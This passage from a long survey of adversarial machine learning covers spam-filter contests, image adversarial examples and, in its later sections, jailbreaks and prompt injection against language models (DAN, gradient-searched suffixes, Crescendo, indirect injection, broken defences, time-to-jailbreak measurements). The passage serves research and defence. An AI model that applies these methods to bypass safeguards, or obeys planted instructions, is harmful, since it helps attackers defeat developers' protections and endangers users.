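| 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 20 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 |

The last column is the classifier's security evaluation curve. A tester who used only the cautious attack would wrongly conclude that accuracy never falls below 50%, because half of that attacker's pictures never reach the real boundary. Reporting only the average smallest change, 3, would also be misleading, because changes of 2 already fool the classifier on 40 pictures.

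The dispute matters less when the tester has the classifier itself and a perfect search, because counting the pictures whose smallest change that fools the classifier exceeds each limit then gives the same curve. But some defences respond differently to small and large changes. Biggio's group tested the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which recognised 28 objects. They added a rule that rejected a picture if its internal features lay far from those of the training pictures. The rule worked only against small changes. Larger ones made the features indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker had chosen, although the picture still did not look like a different object. Most tests of defended image networks, including RobustBench, now use a fixed limit.

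### Whether any attacker has to stay within the limit

A fixed limit on how much an attacker can change an input is realistic only if something forces the attacker to respect it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real cases of such a constraint. Most of the team worked at Google Brain, and it included Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method. The paper sorts attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

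| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

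Well over fifty defence papers assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. People who stream a match illegally make much larger changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues criticised the defence papers for this assumption but exempted the earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion.

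Papers on defences often gave the example of a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works against every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars need to cope with missing signs anyway.

An attacker who can choose his input may be able to submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classified about 87% of them correctly, so an attacker would need about 8 attempts on average, compared with 20 against an ordinary network with 95% accuracy.

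Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed six attempts to cause an error. When they calculated changes to the background alone, the network got every digit wrong. In both cases a person could still read the digit.

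Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper he had co-written. He argued that it matters for security whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models, and that the number of errors on ordinary test pictures is a poor measure of this. With a one-step gradient attack, an attacker can produce at will errors that would almost never occur by chance. He recommended choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one published comparison, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers who kept to the assumed limit were present at least 7.1% of the time.

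Limiting attacks to small changes also has a scientific advantage. A small enough change cannot turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so the correct label stays the same and a program can check thousands of answers without asking a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the limit as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this had not happened by 2018. Goodfellow still thought such work could be useful basic research and later benefit security.

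That is a good reason to run the test, but a weak reason to call a network secure for passing it. Carlini, who had broken more of these defences than almost anyone, took a similar position in his slides for a talk on attacks that matter (Carlini, 2021). He wrote that limits allowing only small changes are irrelevant to malware, and that he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about learning something new from it.

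### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In February 2021, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reported that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years, but that almost 90% of organisations in a recent survey did not feel equipped to protect their models. Researchers and practitioners discussed this gap at another Dagstuhl seminar in July 2022. Kathrin Grosse presented a survey of practitioners, one of whom had responded to the idea of securing machine learning with "Why do so?" Several participants from industry said that real attackers guess.

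The seminar led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a company's deep learning phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used simple tricks that security staff had known for decades.

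Speed may matter more to attackers than efficiency. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few test submissions as possible. The winning team needed 320 submissions but was the last to finish, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on an algorithm. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that criminals would need few resources for the calculation but many to build a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern.

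Attackers also have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones block most attacks, often without machine learning. Users see only the final result, sometimes after a delay, and may not know that a model was involved, so an attacker has very little feedback to use in calculating an attack.

However, Apruzzese and colleagues said that real attackers might use gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet. An attacker can also use researchers' methods without gradients. In 2021 Biggio and others used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful attempts, to add pieces of harmless programs to malware. According to Biggio, this got past some commercial antivirus products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats an attacker without gradients as following much the same search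 as one with gradients, but picking candidate changes at random.

The claim has since been used to argue against adopting defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it in a study of network intrusion detectors, whose models outsiders cannot see or easily query, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little there to justify the resources they require. This reasoning doesn't extend to products that customers can take apart, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance.

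### What each side took from the other

Machine learning researchers adopted the security practice of testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. In 2019 researchers from both backgrounds, including Carlini, Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry, wrote a joint guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers also began to evaluate attacks from the attacker's point of view. At SaTML in 2024, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argued that the total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's efficiency, because queries that a system flags as bad can get an account suspended and so do more harm to the attacker than the others.

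Security researchers gained theory and more powerful ways to calculate attacks. Biggio's group used Xu and colleagues' result on regularisation to protect a detector of malicious Android apps, limiting the detector's largest weight so that an attacker has to change more of the app. In 2025 Biggio's group applied robust training to a web firewall, raising its robustness to disguised database attacks from 40% to more than 90% in the group's own tests.

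The habits spread unevenly. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave any cost in money, and none counted the time of the people involved. Only half released their code. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to publish code without fear of blame for mistakes, and companies to pay outsiders who report flaws in their models, as many already do for ordinary software.

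Shared code can also spread errors. In 2022 Biggio and others reported that widely used libraries contained faulty versions of projected gradient descent, which could make a defence look stronger than it was. Their later project, AttackBench, compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, because researchers presented every new attack as better than the others.

### In 2025 and 2026

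The two communities now share conferences, software and many authors, but still disagree about which problems are worth studying. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They noted that researchers often study a model in isolation, whereas in practice it is part of a larger system.

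In a keynote at a security conference in October 2025, Biggio said the field had spent its first twenty years on toy problems with a clear mathematical form, and had made little progress on them because reliable evaluation is difficult. He thought attacks on language models were more realistic but harder to evaluate, because nobody has clearly defined what makes a language model secure. He still thought it was useful to secure individual models where inputs have few dimensions and the application limits what an attacker can change.

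## Jailbreaks of language models after 2022

Before 2022, most research on adversarial examples used images, partly because a pixel can become slightly brighter without anyone noticing. Text is harder to work with because replacing one word often changes what a sentence means, so a researcher cannot easily claim that the right answer has stayed the same.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes an attack on systems that answer questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang left the existing text unchanged and added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, one question asked for the quarterback in a particular Super Bowl. The added sentence named a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl", and the system gave his name. The average score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

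Two years later, Wallace and colleagues looked for short strings of words that would cause errors whatever text came with them. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), they used the gradient to decide which word to swap next. One trigger cut a model's accuracy at recognising when one sentence implies another from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another made GPT-2, an OpenAI model that generates text rather than assigning labels, write racist passages after text unrelated to race.

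### Prompt injection and ChatGPT

By 2022, developers were building applications on GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, by writing instructions in plain English and putting the user's text after them. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 followed an instruction in the user's text to disregard the developer's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site's database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing forces it to treat one part as instructions and the rest as data.

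OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had trained it to refuse certain requests, and users soon began sharing prompts that got around the refusals. One of the best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". OpenAI changed the model and users rewrote the prompt, much as spammers had rewritten their messages twenty years earlier.

Researchers limited how much an attack on an image classifier could change the image, so that its correct label stayed the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that there is no meaningful limit of this kind for jailbreak prompts, because a chatbot's developer wants it never to explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the prompt.

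Judging whether an attack had worked also became harder. A classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful requires judgement. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to decide whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Attackers no longer needed a copy of the model or any mathematics. Anyone with a browser could try a prompt and read the result at once. The owner of a spam filter can hide its decisions from spammers, but a chatbot has to show its answers to its users, including attackers.

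Developers also had more to lose from jailbreaks than from earlier attacks on research networks, such as the one that made a network label a panda a gibbon. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. The government acted over a jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic trained a new filter to block requests like those used in the jailbreak, but the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

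### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced many jailbreaks to two causes in *Jailbroken* (2023). They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For instance, a user can ask the model to play a character who has no rules, so that staying in character means answering a harmful request.

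The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model learns from overall. If a user translates a request into a rare language or encodes it, the model may still understand it but not recognise that it should refuse.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these two causes and tested them on models including GPT-4 and Claude. They used requests that the developers' own testers had collected, and for each request at least one attack worked. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because a larger model can handle even more kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

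Later attacks mostly fit the same account. Some fill the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. Others spread the request over several turns. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's claim that the attack could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of them.

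### Calculated attacks on chatbots

People found these jailbreaks by experimenting with words. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others asked whether the calculated attacks of earlier adversarial machine learning would work too. They called a model aligned if its developers had trained it to be helpful and harmless. They argued that this training did not prepare models for calculated inputs like those that had fooled almost every other neural network. Some researchers hope that alignment will prevent very capable future systems from causing a catastrophe, but Carlini's group argued that if the stakes are that high, a single successful attack could be devastating.

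The experiments supported the argument only in part. The group could easily alter pictures to cause misbehavior in models that accept them. Existing automatic attacks did not work reliably against models that accept only text, but the group found, by brute force, harmful inputs that those attacks had missed. The attacks therefore failed at least partly because they were weak, as attacks on nonlinear PDF detectors had ten years earlier.

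A stronger attack appeared the following month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a string of 20 tokens to a forbidden request and searched for the string that made the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A model that has started this way usually carries on. The quantity to minimise was

loss = −log P(the reply opens by agreeing | request + added string).

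An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to replace one token in a string of 20. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacements would help. In each round, it keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each position, tests a random 512 of these 5,120 and adopts the best. After 500 rounds, it has tested 256,000 strings.

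An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position first and tested replacements only there. This seemingly minor difference had a large effect on results against Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had published. A single string from the newer method, optimised on 25 harmful requests, worked on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna, a less protected open model, both methods reached 98%.

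Zou and colleagues then tried strings made on open models against commercial chatbots whose workings they could not see. They used 388 harmful requests.

| Target | Request alone | With one string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | With the best of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
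| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. The PaLM 2 figures are generous because its answers varied and the researchers counted a success if any of eight complied. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the strings found with it transferred so well to the GPT models. If so, it served as a surrogate trained partly on the target's outputs, like the substitute Biggio's group trained on a PDF detector's labels. Transfer rose during roughly the first half of the search and then declined, so the later strings fitted quirks of the open models.

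People were still better at some of this work. One of the researchers reworded each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered.

In all these attacks the user is the attacker. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues considered a third party who plants instructions in a web page or email that a user's chatbot will read. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. The attacker gains whatever powers the user has given the model, such as reading files or sending mail.

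### From odd strings to trained classifiers

Zou and colleagues' strings looked like gibberish, so filtering out unlikely text was an obvious defence. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Jain and colleagues, tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If the model gives each token a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, the perplexity is 20.

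If an attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, to an ordinary 180-token message with a perplexity of 20, the perplexity of the whole message rises only to about 40, which a filter might accept. A filter that checks short stretches separately would find one with a perplexity of 20,000. Jailbreaks written in ordinary prose pass both tests. Jain's group also tried paraphrasing the prompt, and found that these simple defences were harder to attack than their equivalents for images, because the attacks available in 2023 searched over text slowly and unreliably.

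Developers later put trained classifiers around the model, somewhat like spam filters. Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write artificial training examples, so the company can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating new data. One classifier checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. This counters many attacks that disguise the question, since the answer still has to contain the forbidden information. A second classifier checks the prompt for attempts to get around the first.

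An answer can also look harmless to a classifier that doesn't know the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore describes a version that judges the answer together with the conversation. Small classifiers check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Some of the small ones are linear probes, which add up weighted values from inside the language model, much as the five-word spam filter adds up words. The system used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These are the developer's own figures, and an attack that got such answers to only some of the questions would not count as a success.

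### Twelve defences and their attackers

Most published defences had faced much easier tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, reported attacks on 12 of them, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. It found that the designers had typically tested their defences with either a fixed collection of old attack prompts or a general-purpose attack that took no account of the defence. The researchers considered this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

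The researchers' own automatic attacks all worked in a loop, proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the best prompts to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful prompts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its own successes. A third used gradients, which were still unreliable on text. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, because they considered a defence insecure if it failed after a day of attacks run on a cluster of processors. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

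| Defence | Method | Success of automatic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
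| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 95% |

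The tests differ from row to row, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences, but the contrast with the older tests is clearer. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1% when Nasr and colleagues used a standard set of old attacks. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. With information about how MELON worked, the attacking program wrote instructions that applied only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95%.

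Nasr and colleagues likened the three defences that trained on attacks to adversarial training on a fixed set of altered images, which had failed for the same reason. Mądry's version of adversarial training had held up better, but it depends on an efficient and reliable search for the worst case, which nobody has for text.

People still beat the programs on a selected set of cases, where the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people, because a case counted as a success if any one of hundreds of contestants succeeded. Even so, the opposite had happened with images, where a simple program found better attacks than any person could. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing a language model is closer to ordinary computer security, in which experts write attacks for a particular target.

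The study shows that the 12 published tests were unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of what a criminal would achieve against a product. In the attacks on detectors, for example, the program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a careful operator would not reveal. The study also did not test Anthropic's classifiers. Nasr and colleagues thought detectors were worth using to stop unsophisticated attackers.

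### Hours and dollars

A better measure for products is how long an expert needs to break them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested developers' models this way, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests instead of one. Davies (2025), who headed the team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that it had broken every model it tested. One model took about 10 minutes to break with a publicly available attack. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in a comparison that UK AISI says concerned biological misuse.

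Safeguards improved mainly on the subjects developers cared about most. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests about biological weapons, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The time also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. When attackers can download a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards altogether, and Davies saw much less progress in protecting these models.

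In a contest that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted jailbreaks. This gave little support to some people's expectation that models would become more resistant as they became more intelligent. Davies attributed the gains in resistance mainly to deliberate work such as building separate classifiers.

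Attackers improved too. Anthropic's first classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attacks, with only one attack fully succeeding. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automatic method that broke both those classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier, using only whether each prompt was blocked. Lowd and Meek's spammer had relied on the same yes-or-no feedback in 2005. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

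The number of hours a jailbreak takes depends on the expert, so the research organisation FAR.AI tried to automate the measurement. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-playing frames and ways of encoding text, which combine into more than 100 million prompts. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas (four kinds of weapon, and cyberattacks).

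| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower limits. If one random combination in 300 had worked, a test of 1,000 would have found at least one about 96% of the time, so working combinations are probably rarer than that or don't exist. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed prompts, not attacks that learn from the model's responses, such as the method that had broken Anthropic's earlier classifiers in February. They also tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the filter that followed the June ban. Newer models have since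 replaced all four.

The previous Claude and GPT models had also withstood the test. The ten biological jailbreaks that experts had found in xAI's Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues doubt that such numbers show progress. In a paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, they argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models. Researchers had not solved even the problem of small changes to images, which had a precise goal and a strong attack that took little compute.

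Evaluation is the most practical of the three difficulties. Checking thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. An attacker can also cause the judge to misclassify answers, and a defence whose filter resembles the judge gets a nearly perfect score because the two make the same mistakes. Companies change their models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

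The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale rates four things from 0 to 3: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The added capability counts most, and its baseline moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 3 one year and 0 a few years later. The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it makes the ratings unsuitable for measuring progress over time.

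Still, the evidence that attacks now take more effort is hard to dismiss. The same team needed 10 minutes for one model and seven hours for another, and the effort required differed more than a hundredfold across FAR.AI's four models under identical conditions. Uncertainty in judging the results could not easily explain gaps that large. Developers made attacks harder partly by setting aside the general question of what counts as harm. Anthropic's classifiers work from a written list of subjects, and its testers ask eight set questions. This answers much of Rando and colleagues' complaint about definitions in the case of biological weapons, but no company has defined many other harms as carefully, and for those Davies's 10 minutes is a better guide to how long an attack takes.

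Making attacks slower and more expensive also protects language models less than it protected websites with CAPTCHAs, where an attacker needed a new answer for every account. The six hours are spent only once, since a universal jailbreak keeps working for anyone who has it until the developer notices and fixes the gap. Attackers can choose the capable model with the weakest defenses, so their price in July 2026 was closer to $58 than to $14,000. The real price is higher where companies suspend accounts that send suspicious prompts, which neither measurement includes.

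A filter cannot detect prompt injection from subject or wording alone, because deleting a file is harmless if the user asked for it and harmful if a web page did. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one injection that presented a deletion as routine company policy got past a detector. In late 2026 Gray Swan published a comparison of models, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. At the lower rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 similar users would still succeed against about 23 of them.

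## Competitions and government research programmes

Figures for how long a jailbreak takes depend on who attacked, how hard they tried and which version of the model they faced. Contest organisers set these conditions in advance for every team, and so decide what the teams work on. The condition that most affects how to interpret the scores is whether the defenders had to finish their defence before the attackers began.

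### Spam filters at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of experiments run by the US standards agency NIST, tested spam filters from 2005 to 2007. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo coordinated the tests. According to Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, the first round tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages and was meant to allow controlled experiments rather than to pick a winner.

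*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes how a program gave each filter the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The filter classified and scored each message, and the program then gave it the correct classification before sending the next one. Three of the four collections were the private mail of individuals, who ran the filters themselves. The fourth, which was public, combined 43,000 messages from Enron with about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. The organisers edited the spam to look as if Enron's server had received it in 2001 and 2002, and searched for signs that would reveal the added spam, such as wrong daylight saving times.

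Establishing which messages were spam took a lot of work. One mailbox owner had corrected his filter's mistakes for eight months, yet 421 of the messages he had left marked as legitimate were spam. Without a recheck, the best filters would have appeared to block more than ten times as much legitimate mail as they actually did.

Cormack and Lynam did not report plain accuracy, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an advertisement. They reported the error rates for legitimate mail and spam separately, along with the probability that a random legitimate message gets a higher spam score than a random spam message. The best filter overall, from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, misfiled 0.38% of legitimate mail and 1.24% of spam, and gave the legitimate message the higher spam score in about one pair in 2,000. It still missed 11.74% of the spam in the smallest mailbox.

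Other researchers used TREC's test as a benchmark. For example, *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training* (2006) reported that a simple filter using only the words in the subject line and headers would have ranked first or second on several of TREC's measures.

In 2006 the organisers added a test in which the filter learned the correct answer only after about 1,000 further messages, and another in which it could ask about a limited number of messages. They also collected newer mail from two of the same people. The lowest ranking error of any filter fell from 0.045% to 0.036% on one person's mail and from 0.231% to 0.130% on the other's. Cormack (2007) concluded in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters". Because the filters had improved as well as the spam, the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change. The Slovenian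 institute's entries did slightly worse than before on the first person's mail and better on the second's, so they showed no general decline.

The 2007 collection contained every message that one server received between April and July, 75,419 in all. In one test, filters received the correct labels for only the first 10,000 messages, roughly the first 12 days. A filter from Cormack's own university misfiled 0.58% of legitimate mail and 0.08% of spam over the whole period, according to TREC's results. Spam evidently did not change enough in three months to defeat a filter that had stopped receiving labels.

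### Whether the spam contests had an opponent

Fawcett (2004) complained in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers generally treated spam as a static text classification problem. TREC's later spam contest partly addressed this by requiring filters to learn as mail arrived. Real spammers had written the spam, and many had tried to evade the filters of the time, but none had seen the filters in the contest. The organisers also fixed the sequence of messages beforehand so that others could repeat the experiment, which meant that no opponent could react to the filters. Nobody searched for words that would get spam past the entries, as Lowd and Meek did with their own filters in 2005, or sent emails full of dictionary words to corrupt their training.

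A proposed "Live Spam Challenge" came closer to testing filters against adversaries who could adapt. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes a plan to run filters against each other for 24 hours on mail as it arrived. Spammers could in principle have adapted, but they would have had only one day and no reason to respond to a handful of experimental filters.

The spam challenge at the 2006 ECML/PKDD conference, a European meeting on machine learning and data mining, was about the differences between mailboxes and involved no opponent. Bickel (2006) explained in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006* that email providers wanted to spare users the work of labelling spam, so they had to train filters on mail from other sources. In the main task, teams received 4,000 labelled messages and had to rank the messages in three other people's unlabelled inboxes, each containing 2,500.

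In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer reports that a support vector machine misclassified 0.95% of messages from the collection it had trained on and 20.56% of messages from another inbox. The error rate for naive Bayes rose from 3.1% to 51.2%, which is worse than random guessing, since half the mail was spam.

Successful entries used the unlabelled inbox. Junejo, Yousaf and Karim, in *A Two-Pass Statistical Approach for Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering*, describe a filter that first labels the inbox using word weights from the general collection, then recalculates the weights from its own labels and classifies everything again. With the best settings, found after the contest, the second pass raised average accuracy from 85% to 96%. The method would have helped a real spammer, because any spam that got past the first pass would have counted as legitimate mail when the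 filter recalculated its weights.

The format also removed many of the tricks spammers used. Teams received only numbered words and their counts, so they could not see headers, hidden text or pictures. The data became useful for other work. Peterson, Kanani and Marathe (2025), in *ECML PKDD 2006 Discovery Challenge dataset*, list it as a dataset for domain adaptation, the transfer of a model from one data source to another.

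Some participants later modelled the spammer. In *Highly Scalable Discriminative Spam Filtering*, Brückner, Haider and Scheffer drew lessons from their 2006 TREC entry, and three years later Brückner and Scheffer published their first prediction game.

### NIPS 2017

Google Brain ran a contest at NIPS 2017 in which teams competed to attack and defend image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that designers who test their own defences choose the attacks themselves, while independent teams have a strong incentive to break those defences.

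Teams could submit a defence, an attack that aimed for any wrong label, or an attack that aimed for a chosen one. The organisers received 107 defences, 91 attacks of the first kind and 65 of the second. They ran the attacks on 5,000 secret pictures, capped the change at between 4 and 16 of 255 brightness levels, and gave every altered picture to every defence. A defence's score was the share of these pictures it classified correctly.

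The final deadline for both attacks and defences was 1 October 2017. The attacking programs could not send test pictures to the defences, so they relied on transfer from other networks. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its attack changed the picture in small steps, choosing the direction of each step from the running total of the gradients so far. Suppose the gradients for one pixel in four successive steps are +3, +2, −1 and +2. An ordinary attack moves the pixel up, up, down and up. The running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the Tsinghua attack moves it up every time. This keeps the attack from following quirks of one network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) explains that the team also attacked eight networks at once.

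The winning defence used a second network to remove the attacker's changes. The team altered pictures with many kinds of attack, then trained the cleaning network so that the classifier's upper layers responded to a cleaned picture as they did to the original.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy under its most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's cleaning network | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
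| Random enlargement and placement | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes's entry | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' adversarially trained baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The ranking used the average, and Kurakin and colleagues calculated the last column only afterwards. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defences' scores. The winning defence made about 34,000 mistakes, of which a single attack caused about 4,400, or 13%. The average describes an attacker who picks one of the 145 attacks at random, whereas a real attacker would pick the most damaging one. The defence that did best against its most damaging attack came 24th.

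Attackers who knew the winning defence did even better. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini reported in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that existing techniques reduced the Tsinghua method's accuracy to 0% with changes of only 4 brightness levels. The accuracy of the runner-up, random enlargement, also fell to 0% that year.

The contest therefore measured resistance to attacks prepared by teams that could not see the defence. This still matters for a service that hides its model, although the protection depends on secrecy. The baseline network was public, and the Tsinghua team included it among the eight networks it attacked, which may be why the baseline's worst-case score was so low.

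### Letting the attacker go second

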